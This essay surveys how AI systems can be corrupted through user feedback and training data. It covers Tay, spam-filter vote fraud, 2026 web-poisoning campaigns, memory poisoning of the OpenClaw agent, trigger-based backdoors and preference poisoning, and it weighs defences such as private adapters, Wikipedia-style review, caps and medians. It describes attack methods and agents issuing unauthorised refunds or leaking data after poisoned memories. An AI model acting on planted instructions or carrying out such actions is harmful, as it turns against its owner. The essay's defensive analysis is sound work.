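The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after it posted offensive messages. Microsoft's Peter Lee said that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" took place within a day of the launch. PCWorld reported at the time that Lee admitted a critical oversight but did not explain how the attack worked. Many observers believed that users asked Tay to repeat phrases and that Tay then added them to its vocabulary.

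Tay is weak evidence about training, because if the bot mostly repeated what people had just typed, its developers could have had the same trouble with a model that never learned anything. It is better evidence that many people will put effort into corrupting a public chatbot when the only reward is seeing it misbehave.

Spam filters provide firmer evidence, because they learn from users' reports and spammers earn money when they fail. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using accounts hijacked from other people to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes confused the filter and let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. A new detection method found 1.1 million accounts that might have been compromised. Many of the hijacked accounts presumably had an honest history from their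 original owners.

The practice continued. By Bursztein's count, spammers made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. Users have attacked ratings for other reasons too. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the ranking of CNN's app.

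Bursztein advised services to limit the share of training data that a small group of users or addresses can supply, to compare each new filter with the previous one, and to release it only if it correctly classifies a curated set of examples. He did not conclude that they should stop learning from their users. A spam filter has little alternative to learning from them, because users' reports are one of the few ways to find out which messages people wanted. The developer of an assistant can also pay annotators or build automatic tests, so it could ban live feedback more easily, though it would still give up the evidence from real use that Cursor values.

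In 2026, opponents of AI began to organise attacks on its training data. Poison Fountain, launched in January, offers website owners links to faulty code. They can hide the links in their pages so that AI companies' web crawlers collect the code. The project's stated aim is to damage machine intelligence, which it describes as a threat to the human species. According to Futurism, a source for the project said its members work for major US AI companies.

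A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI also appeared in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit calls the community satire and has not acted against it. One coordinated set of posts led the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to temporarily repeat the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary may well have drawn on posts from a web search, in which case nobody had changed the model's weights.

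Other campaigns have different motives. An article in Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning to civil disobedience and to workers' sabotage in labour disputes. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists who subtly alter their pictures so that AI systems learn less from them. Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that companies selling peptides flooded a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence the answers of ChatGPT and Google. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data.

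All of these campaigns target text on the web, and none of the reports describes an attack through an assistant's feedback buttons. Web text is the easier target for people who oppose AI in general, because it can reach many companies' models at once and posting it does not require talking to an assistant. Feedback reaches one company's model, and only if that company trains on it.

But someone with a narrower goal might prefer feedback. A false web page has to get through the filtering that TechRadar says makes commercial models hard to poison, and even then it has no effect until a developer trains a new model. In a system like Cursor's, an accepted rating could influence the deployed model the same day. The campaigns of 2026 show that hobbyists, businesses and political propagandists will all spend time trying to change what AI systems say. Whether they start manipulating feedback probably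 depends on how many assistants learn from it and how well the attacks work.

### Confining feedback to the person who gave it

Developers could keep user feedback out of the shared model and still let the assistant adapt to each user. They could store what it learns from a user either as written notes in that user's private memory or in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server applies only to that user's requests.

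Most adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In the notation of Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, the adapter for user $u$ adds an update $D_u=s\,B_uA_u$ to a table of the model's weights, $W$, so that the user's requests run on

$$W_u = W + s\,B_uA_u$$

Here $A_u$ and $B_u$ are two thin tables of numbers, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an $A_u$ with eight rows and a $B_u$ with eight columns contain only 65,536 together. Training on the user's feedback changes $A_u$ and $B_u$ but not $W$, so a false rating cannot affect anyone else's answers.

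This protection depends on keeping the adapter private. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares individual adapters with one shared adapter trained on all users. Both leave the underlying model unchanged, but a shared adapter would still pass anything false it learned to every user, just as shared model weights do. Hillel and colleagues used LoRA adapters to train their poisoned models.

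Private adapters need a manageable amount of storage. The ones that Sui and colleagues tested had 4.19 million parameters each, which comes to about 8.4 terabytes for a million users at two bytes per parameter. The more serious drawback is that users no longer benefit from each other's corrections. If a thousand people run into the same fault, each has to teach the assistant separately.

Sui and colleagues measured how much separately trained adapters have in common. They found the 32 directions that best described how training one group of users' adapters had changed the model's outputs, then checked how much of the change in other users' adapters lay along the same directions. On four tasks the share was between 54% and 68%, compared with less than 1% for 32 random directions. By this measure, more than half of what each adapter had learned was not specific to its user. Adapters trained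 on randomly grouped data also overlapped considerably, so some of the overlap probably reflects the task rather than similarity between people.

The size of a change does not prove that it is useful, but users who shared a model in the OpenClaw-RL simulations also got suitable answers sooner than users with separate models. If the owner of a private model praises a mistake, nobody else's feedback will correct it.

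LINEUP, a system proposed by Sui and colleagues, could serve as a compromise. It trains shared components on one set of users and then freezes them. For each new user it adjusts only eight numbers, which control how the shared components correct the model for that person. LINEUP did better than private adapters on all 12 measures across six personalisation tasks, such as predicting the ratings a person would give. A developer could recruit and vet the first set of users, and everyone else would benefit from pooled learning without being able to change the shared weights.

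Sui and colleagues designed LINEUP to save parameters and did not test it against attackers. Its frozen components learn nothing from the people who use the assistant afterwards, so they will miss new faults and new kinds of request. LINEUP also postpones the problem more than it solves it, because the developer has to decide again whose feedback to include when retraining those components.

### When the private memory is the target

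Confinement protects other users from a malicious owner, but an outsider may still try to teach the owner's assistant. Companies already do this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found websites with buttons that offer to summarise the page with AI. Clicking one also sends the visitor's assistant hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These companies wanted the same bias in recommendations that a seller might seek by poisoning a shared model.

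The consequences can be worse when the assistant acts on its owner's behalf. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied the OpenClaw assistant without training its weights. They are not the team that built OpenClaw-RL. OpenClaw keeps files on what it has learned, its owner, its own rules, and the skills it can use, some of which contain programs. It reads these files in later sessions and updates many of them itself, which lets it adapt to its owner but also gives an attacker files to alter.

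The researchers ran OpenClaw on a real computer with access to a Gmail account, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and local files. They defined 12 harmful outcomes, including leaked medical records, unauthorised refunds and deleted work. In most tests they planted false content in one session and sent an ordinary-looking request in another. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

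Across four leading models from early 2026, the agent did so in an average of about a quarter of cases without poisoning. Poisoning any one type of stored content raised the average to between roughly two-thirds and three-quarters. The most resistant model did much better than the others, but its rate still more than tripled. In one case, the researchers planted a note that made large batches of refunds look like an established habit. The agent later issued the refunds without checking, although it had asked for confirmation when the note was absent.

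The researchers delivered these attacks themselves, so the rates apply only when an attacker can get a message or a malicious skill to the agent. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a more indirect route, in which OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, picked up malicious instructions from outside material. It found no consistent decline in the attack's success after up to five harmless interactions, and in several settings the poisoned memory still worked most of the time. Ordinary use therefore does not reliably remove malicious instructions from a private memory.

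The best defence that Wang and colleagues tried made the agent go through a safety checklist before acting. It stopped most attacks that relied on false memories or false information about the owner, but had much less effect on malicious skills, whose programs can run without the model reading them. The researchers also told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. This cut the share of malicious changes accepted from 87% to 5%, but it also cut the share of legitimate changes accepted from 100% to about 6%.

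In daily use, an owner could approve the legitimate changes, so the loss need not be that large. But the owner would have to examine every lesson and might approve a false one that looked routine. The agent's own judgment was little help in telling false lessons from legitimate ones.

Confinement also has to cover everything the developer does with the data. If a company keeps each user's memory private but later trains its shared model on everyone's conversations, answers shaped by poisoned memories could still affect the shared weights.

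A poisoned personal agent can harm its owner more than a slightly biased shared model would, since the agent may control the owner's email, money and files. But an attacker who wants to harm many people has to reach many separate agents. A personal agent is also easier to repair, because its owner can delete a bad note from its memory, while a developer cannot delete one bad lesson from a shared model's weights.

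## The case for borrowing the safeguards of Wikipedia and similar platforms

A developer could let users' feedback shape the shared model without trusting all of it, by using several layers of defence that each stop some of the abuse the others miss. Wikipedia has worked this way for two decades. Almost anyone can change most of its articles, and a change reaches everyone at once, as it does with a shared model.

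Wikipedia is an example of peer production, a term *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses for loosely coordinated contributors who work for reputation, for their own use of the result and in return for the work of others. The paper argues that these contributors already maintain much of what AI developers rely on, including benchmarks and software libraries. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) had Wikipedia editors jointly build a dataset for testing AI tools, and they expect the general process to work in other communities if each adds its own protections against bad actors. For example, Wikipedia might admit only registered users, and Reddit might consider a member's karma, a score that reflects how other users have received their posts.

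### What happens to a bad edit

Before storing an edit, Wikipedia's software checks it against rules called edit filters. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) gives the example of a new user who tries to add a meaningless string of letters and digits to the top of the article on sea otters. One filter looks for new accounts that add text with at least five capital letters in a row. The string matches, so the user sees a warning and can revise the text or report a false alarm.

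A filter can also tag an edit for later attention, limit how often someone repeats an action, or refuse the edit. Wikipedia's guidelines reserve refusal for severe cases that nearly all well-meaning editors would object to, and for cases on which the community has agreed. The editors who manage filters first set a new one to only log matches, until they can judge whether the problem is common enough to need a filter. They hide the rules aimed at persistent vandals, who could otherwise word their edits to avoid them. In January 2019, the public could not read 91 of the 201 active filters on English Wikipedia.

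An edit that passes the filters goes live. Within seconds, a bot called ClueBot NG estimates how likely the edit is to be vandalism and reverts it if it looks suspicious enough. Volunteer patrollers review the less obvious cases and decide what to revert. A machine-learning service called ORES scores edits for them, and tools such as Huggle list the suspicious ones and let patrollers quickly revert an edit and warn its author.

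Some bad edits look harmless to a patroller. Registered users can keep a watchlist of articles they wrote or care about and check any changes. These users often know the subject, so they are more likely to spot a plausible falsehood.

Administrators respond to repeated trouble by protecting a page or blocking an account. Protection can limit editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. Both measures stop an edit before any filter examines it.

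These safeguards all depend on Wikipedia's public history, which keeps the earlier versions of each page and shows which account made each change. Anyone can compare two versions, restore the better one and check the account's other edits. The safeguards also support each other. One bot reads the filters' log and tells administrators which accounts have triggered certain filters, and one filter tags edits that undo the work of anti-vandalism bots. Geiger and Halfaker found in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013) that when the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG was down, other editors eventually reverted the bad edits, though more slowly.

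A falsehood can still get past every safeguard. In 2005, a false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had taken part in the assassination of John F. Kennedy stayed in his Wikipedia biography for about four months before a friend noticed it. Copies stayed up on other websites for another three weeks.

### The same layers around a model

Each safeguard has a rough counterpart for an assistant that learns from feedback.

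| On Wikipedia | In a feedback pipeline | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Feedback item: a prompt, the model's answer and the user's reaction | The item does not show what the model will learn from it |
| Page | The model's behaviour on a topic | There is no fixed text to read, and topics overlap |
| Edit filter | Rules that log, hold or discard feedback before training | Very little |
| Automatic revert | Software that removes suspicious feedback from the next batch | It works only before training |
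| Patrol with machine flags | Reviewers who read the most suspicious feedback | They need access to private conversations |
| Watchlist | Topic monitor that puts the same questions to each checkpoint | Someone has to choose the topics and questions |
| Page protection | Limits on whose feedback counts on a topic | Software has to recognise the topic |
| Block | Ignoring an account's feedback | Earlier lessons stay in the weights |
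| Edit history | Log of which feedback entered which checkpoint | It records what went in, not the effect |
| Revert by any editor | Rollback or retraining | Only the developer can do it |

Suppose a dozen accounts start praising answers that recommend a certain software package. A filter could detect the repeated name, at first only logging the matches and later holding such feedback for review. If some of the feedback still reached training, a topic monitor could test every new checkpoint with a few hundred questions about software and report a jump in how often the package came up. A person would then have to decide whether the package had simply become popular. If it had not, staff could ignore feedback from the dozen accounts, stop counting feedback on that topic from new accounts, and use the log to find the last checkpoint trained before the campaign began.

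The feedback log needs to keep mistakes as well as good data. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository of AI test results in which accepted records never change, and errors lead to an explicit correction or retraction. With a feedback log like this, staff who discovered that an item was false could still see which checkpoints had been trained on it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

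The public can inspect Wikipedia's edits, but feedback to an AI assistant comes from private conversations that usually only the developer can see. Publishing them would expose what people had asked. As a result, nobody outside the company can notice that forty accounts have sent the same correction, and someone harmed by a false answer cannot look up where it came from. In October 2026, the foundation that runs Wikipedia released a list of edits it attributed to OpenAI's agents (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). The agents had broken Wikipedia's rules, which allow bots only if their operators disclose them and editors approve. If they had sent feedback to an assistant instead, only the assistant's developer could have compiled such a list.

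An edit is also easier to review than feedback, because comparing two versions of a page shows exactly which words changed. A thumbs-up shows only which answer a user liked, and training on it may change the assistant's answers to other questions. In the coin-flip attack by Hillel and colleagues, for example, a reviewer would have seen odd requests followed by praise, but not their effect on later answers.

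Removing one item after training is harder still. On Wikipedia, an editor can usually delete an old sentence and leave later changes to the rest of the page as they are. In the simplest form of training, each update changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch of feedback, $\eta$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is the direction in which the loss on item $i$ rises fastest. Suppose a bad item $j$ was in the first batch, $B_0$. Without it, the weights after that batch would have been $\theta_1'=\theta_1+\eta\nabla\ell_j(\theta_0)$, so at this point the developer could cancel its effect exactly. After one more batch, the difference between the two versions is

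$$\theta_2'-\theta_2=\eta\nabla\ell_j(\theta_0)-\eta\sum_{i\in B_1}\big[\nabla\ell_i(\theta_1')-\nabla\ell_i(\theta_1)\big]$$

The first term is the bad item's direct effect on the model. The sum is its effect on what the model learned from everyone else's feedback in the second batch, and each further batch adds another such indirect effect.

The developer could go back to the checkpoint before the bad item and retrain on all the other feedback. In a live system, even that would not fully undo the damage, because later users were reacting to a model that had already learned from the bad item. Without that item, they would have seen different answers and given different feedback.

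Finally, users of an assistant cannot revert a bad lesson themselves. A user who notices a false answer can complain, but the complaint only becomes one more item in a later batch.

Filters, account blocks and limits on whose feedback counts carry over best, because they act before training, while each piece of feedback is still a separate record. Automatic removal carries over too, if it also happens before training. Patrolling could work if reviewers saw enough of a conversation to judge it without invading the user's privacy. Watchlists, public edit history and the right to revert need substitutes, because they rely on outsiders who can read the shared text and change it.

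### Letting users write the tests

People who cannot see an assistant's training data can still agree on how it should behave and test whether it does. Wikibench, which Kuo and colleagues built, lets a community create such a test for tools that detect vandalism. It adds a small form to the page where patrollers compare an article before and after an edit. Patrollers use the form to record whether the edit damages the article, whether the editor meant well and how confident they are in these judgments.

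Each edit then gets a public page showing everyone's labels and one primary label, meant to express the consensus. The first label submitted becomes the primary one, and any editor can change it. The software does not take a majority vote, because Wikipedia's editors prefer to settle such questions by discussion.

Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. They disagreed about whether adding too many links counts as damage, and rewrote the definition together. One editor saw nothing wrong with adding a photograph of a coffee product from Southeast Asia until a participant from Singapore pointed out that a company logo made it a copyright violation. Kuo and colleagues also found 33 edits whose Wikibench labels differed from those of an older system, in which one person labelled each edit alone. Five other editors discussed these edits without knowing the earlier labels,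 and their conclusions matched the Wikibench labels more often than the older ones.

The new Wikibench dataset reversed an earlier comparison of two AI models. ORES had learned from editors' explicit judgments about damage, while the newer Revert-Risk had learned from which edits people reverted. Revert-Risk's developers found that it beat ORES in almost all scenarios when they used reverts as the correct answer. On the Wikibench data, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen damaging edit above a randomly chosen harmless one. In one case, an editor had removed vandalism and the vandal kept reverting the repair. Revert-Risk correctly predicted the revert, but in doing so it flagged the repair as the problem.

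Developers could make the same mistake with an assistant, because a thumbs-down, like a revert, shows that somebody objected but not that the objection was right. A developer could ask a community to agree on good answers to contested questions, test each checkpoint against those answers instead of more user ratings, and hold back any that did worse.

Kuo and colleagues did not test whether such a community could withstand an attack. They recruited, trained and offered to pay the 12 editors, none of whom tried to sabotage the labels. One participant worried that less experienced editors would follow the "big guys". The participants excluded edits that only administrators could see, partly because some wanted the data to be entirely transparent. But attackers can learn from a fully public test which topics the developer checks, and Wikipedia hides some of its filters to avoid the same problem.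 Keeping part of the test secret would help, though users would have to trust the developer about that part.

A community would also have to keep revising its test. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes building a model of article quality with Dutch Wikipedians as a cycle in which the model reflects the community's idea of quality and building the model changes that idea.

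Another substitute is to keep the lessons out of the model's weights. *Prompt Commons* (2025), a proposal for AI used in cities, stores a model's instructions as plain text in a shared repository. Residents and community groups can propose changes, and maintainers record who made each one, when and why. A bad instruction remains readable and easy to delete, like a note in an assistant's memory. This restores most of what makes a wiki easy to repair. But a prompt has room for far fewer lessons than a model's weights, so it suits general rules better than thousands of small corrections.

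### Who would read it all?

Wikipedia once had a tool, similar to a feedback button, that invited readers to comment on articles without editing them. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Article feedback/Version 5/Report*, readers of the English edition left about 672,000 comments. Editors featured or resolved around 65,000 of them and never reviewed about 560,000. Across the English, French and German editions, editors marked an average of 12% as useful and 17% as inappropriate. Most editors thought the useful comments were not worth the work of moderating the rest, and the foundation removed the tool in March 2014.

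The comments may have been better than those figures suggest. *Article Feedback tool faces community resistance* (The ed17, 2013) reports a test in which at least two editors found 40% of a random sample helpful. Readers of the article who examined another sample put the share closer to 10%, so editors disagreed about what was useful.

Oliver Keyes, who dealt with the community for the foundation, admitted that there were probably too few people to moderate everything. He argued that a wiki always lets some bad contributions through in exchange for good ones. That was reasonable for comments that changed nothing until an editor acted on them. But feedback used for training takes effect unless somebody stops it, so a similar backlog would be much more dangerous.

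Automated flagging can reduce the work of human review. Kuo and colleagues quote an estimate that people would need 483 hours a day to review all 290,000 daily edits across Wikipedia's language editions, and that a model flagging likely damage could cut this by 90%. But the estimate allows only six seconds per edit. Someone reviewing feedback on an AI assistant has to read a conversation and check the answer, which might take a minute. At that rate, reviewing a tenth of 290,000 conversations would still take 483 hours.

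Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, publishes a note only if people who usually disree rate it as helpful. A language model drafts some of the notes and revises them in response to contributors' feedback. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examined 19,146 of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. The feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when active contributors challenged a draft's main claim. But these notes were published less often than notes written entirely by people or entirely by AI, and a major reason was that too few people took part. The rating rule should make it harder for a group with one shared view to publish a note on its own, but it works only if enough people with different views rate each draft.

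Volunteers on these platforms are already under strain. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* notes that Wikipedia has grown but has fewer administrators than it used to. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) argues that AI-generated submissions are overwhelming reviewers at nearly every peer production project, and that Wikipedia banned almost all contributions written with language models because so many were unacceptable. Attackers could use the same models to produce plausible feedback in bulk. A commercial assistant's developer could hire reviewers, but it would pay for every item they read, while an attacker could generate more at very little cost.

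## Does honest feedback outweigh a coordinated minority?

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 honest ratings in a month, and 40 of them concern a rare food allergy. A supplement company then arranges 100 more, all favorable ratings of answers that say its product cures the allergy. The company's ratings make up 0.01% of the total but 71% of those on the allergy.

Whether dilution works therefore depends on how much honest feedback touches the attackers' target. If $N$ honest ratings arrive, a share $q$ of them concerns the topic, and the attackers send $m$ ratings, then the attackers' share of the topic is

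$$\frac{m}{m+qN}$$

With one million honest ratings across all topics, 100 coordinated ratings make up 71% of those on the allergy. Doubling the honest ratings to two million lowers this share only to 56%. Lowering it to 10% would take 900 honest ratings on the allergy, or 22.5 million in total if the same fraction of honest ratings concerned the allergy. On a popular topic with 20,000 honest ratings, 100 coordinated ratings would make up only 0.5%.

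Ratings on other topics offer little protection, even though they train the same weights. Let $u$ be the log-odds that the model gives the false claim. In the simplest form of training, an update on a batch $B$ of $|B|$ ratings changes $u$ by about

$$\Delta u\approx-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla u\cdot\nabla\ell_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell_i$ the loss on rating $i$. The product $\nabla u\cdot\nabla\ell_i$ measures how much learning from that rating also changes the model's answer about the supplement. It is close to zero for a rating of some holiday advice, but has the same sign for every colluding rating.

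Unrelated ratings can still weaken the attack if the developer enlarges the batches to include them. Hillel and colleagues kept their batches small, which may be why 10,000 ordinary examples did not dilute their 100 poisoned ones.

### When the number of bad examples matters more than their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced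 gibberish after the phrase, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A second experiment was closer to learning from feedback, because it started with a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

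The trigger probably explains much of this result. Honest data never contains the attacker's secret phrase, so every example that includes it comes from the attacker, however large the dataset grows. The experiments show that dilution fails when no honest feedback covers the target, but not how many honest corrections it would take to cancel 100 false ratings on the same question.

The timing of the poisoned examples may also matter. When Souly and colleagues packed many of them into each batch, the attack needed more in total. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. If that is right, the supplement company would do better to spread its ratings over many training cycles than to send them all on one day.

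It is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned examples holds for the much larger models behind commercial assistants. Two follow-ups from 2026 used models with at most 8 billion parameters. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples made models leak their private training data. As the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, the rate of near-verbatim leaks stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% on one model and 6.0% and 6.3% on the other.

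*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some reason to expect larger models to recover better from poisoning. Its attackers planted text in public discussions to make models favour one named entity over another. Later training to follow instructions removed part of this bias. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. An assistant that learns from live feedback may not get this benefit, because the poisoned ratings arrive in the last stage of training and are followed only by more feedback.

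### Poisoned preferences and the powers behind them

Three earlier studies poisoned preference data, the kind that ratings produce. *PoisonBench*, by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one attack, the researchers rewrote preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and added "What do you think?" to the prompts as a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise six organisations and groups, including Coca-Cola and refugees, without a trigger and whatever the user asked. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs to make models generally harmful.

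| Attack | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Result | What the attacker could do that a user cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, with trigger | 3% | Mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model | Rewrite the preferred answer |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, no trigger | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attempts succeeded | Write the answers, and poison an earlier training stage too |
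| Pathmanathan and colleagues, trigger, selected pairs | 0.5% | Harmful answers | Pick the most influential pairs from the whole dataset |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, trigger, random pairs | 4–5% | Similar harm | Alter other people's prompts and labels |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger, selected pairs | 25% | As effective as 50% at random | Pick the most influential pairs from the whole dataset |

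The lowest rate depended on unusually extensive access. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a copy of the model on clean data, then found the pairs on which it most strongly preferred the honest choice and swapped those. DPO gives these swapped pairs the most weight, so falsifying them did the most damage. The choice of pairs did not transfer well between models. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, so an outsider would struggle to find them without a copy of the deployed model.

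Someone who wants to influence ordinary users also has little use for a secret trigger, because those users will never type it. The results without triggers are more relevant, and they differ widely. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed a quarter of the data and called that impractical, while Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded with 1%. Their different goals may explain part of the gap. An attacker who wants a model to be harmful on every subject works against thousands of honest labels that reward harmless answers, but one who only wants to influence what it writes about Coca-Cola faces few honest labels on that subject.

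Another part of the gap comes from who wrote the answers. The attackers in *Best-of-Venom* used a second language model to write fluent praise or criticism of the target, and this text also went into the supervised stage, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could corrupt only the preferences would probably succeed only if the clean model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. A user who can only press a rating button is more like this attacker. *Best-of-Venom* suggests drawing the preference data and the supervised data from different sources as a defence.

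A model that learns a false preference may not show it in its responses. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoned pairs made up 10% of the DPO data. The models came to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, their fitted curve was

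$$\log f=143.37\,r-7.41$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ the poisoned share. By this formula, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. They conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour, but the formula gives little support for that at the bottom of the range. At 0.01% it implies an increase of about 1.4% on a starting frequency of 0.06%. The dataset kept the same size throughout, so the number of poisoned pairs rose along with their share, and the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

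### Caps and medians

A developer can limit a bloc's influence by changing how ratings are combined. In the allergy example, suppose the 40 honest users each rate the false claim −1 and all the colluding ratings are +1. The plain average is +0.43, so the claim looks popular. The developer could cap each account's influence on the topic at that of one rating, or take the median across accounts, which is the middle value when accounts are sorted by rating.

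| Source of the 100 colluding ratings | Plain average | Average with the cap | Median of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 accounts, 20 ratings each | +0.43 | −0.78 | −1 |
| 25 accounts, 4 ratings each | +0.43 | −0.23 | −1 |
| 100 accounts, 1 rating each | +0.43 | +0.43 | +1 |

If each account is capped at $c$, then $a$ accounts can contribute at most $ac$, whatever they send. This bound holds for any share of attackers, but the cap protects the result only while honest accounts on the topic outnumber colluding ones. The cap also has to apply to each topic separately, because a limit of 50 ratings a month across all topics would not restrict an account that sent 20 ratings about one allergy. Once the cap is in place, the outcome depends on how many accounts the company can obtain.

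Taking the median guarantees that the result stays within the range of the honest ratings, as long as attackers hold fewer than half of the accounts on the topic. This is most useful for graded scores. If 40 honest users give an answer 2 out of 10 and ten attackers give it 10, the average rises to 3.6 but the median stays at 2. Attackers can still move the median within the honest range, and this becomes easy when honest users disagree. If 24 of the 40 honest users rejected a claim and 16 believed it, nine colluding accounts could reverse the result.

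Both calculations assume that the developer has already grouped the ratings by topic. In normal use, each answer comes from a separate conversation and usually gets one rating, so there is nothing to take a median of. To group the ratings, software would have to recognise that 140 differently worded answers all concern the same claim about the same supplement.

### Training methods that expect false labels

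Some training methods build the correction into the loss instead. A robust version of DPO, called rDPO, assumes that each label is wrong with a known probability $\varepsilon$. If $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair and $\ell'$ is the loss with the two answers swapped, the method trains on

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the errors can be made to cancel on average. Let $\ell$ be the loss under the true label and $\ell'$ the loss under the flipped label. Each pair contributes $(1-\varepsilon)\ell-\varepsilon\ell'$ to the corrected loss with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $(1-\varepsilon)\ell'-\varepsilon\ell$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The $\ell'$ terms cancel in the expected value, which leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)\ell$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives the loss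 under the true label. This correction works for any error rate below one half.

A coordinated group breaks the assumption that errors are random. In the allergy example, the overall error rate is about 0.0001, so a correction based on that figure would barely change the training loss. On the allergy topic, the error rate is 0.71, which is too high for the correction to work.

*PoisonBench* tested rDPO once and found an average attack success score of 28.6, slightly lower than the 30.0 for plain DPO. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe rDPO as the more vulnerable method. A variant called IPO was less vulnerable than either, at 22.7, and they suggest that it overfits less to the training pairs.

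Other methods assume that the attacker can falsify only a limited number of comparisons, rather than a limited share. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues propose one for systems that learn from comparisons as they arrive. Their algorithm raises its estimates of how good the options are by an amount that depends on the limit, so that it keeps trying options the attacker has made look bad. They prove that it withstands any attacker within the limit, and test it in simulations. A fixed number fits the findings on constant amounts of poison better than a percentage does, but the developer has to know the number in advance.

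Methods from economics try to remove the incentive to lie. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from human feedback are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest participant can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, a person greatly exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that person, cares about, because the exaggeration also shifts the outcome on features that do matter.

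They also prove that full protection can greatly reduce average satisfaction. With $k$ participants, any strategyproof method can end up providing only $1/k$ of the average satisfaction that the best model would. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can exploit must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either can turn out badly for everyone else.

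To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median of those values across people, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the model that does best under the least favourable estimate. No individual can then gain much by lying. If there are $d$ features and each person makes $n$ comparisons, the shortfall from the best model is at most on the order of

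$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

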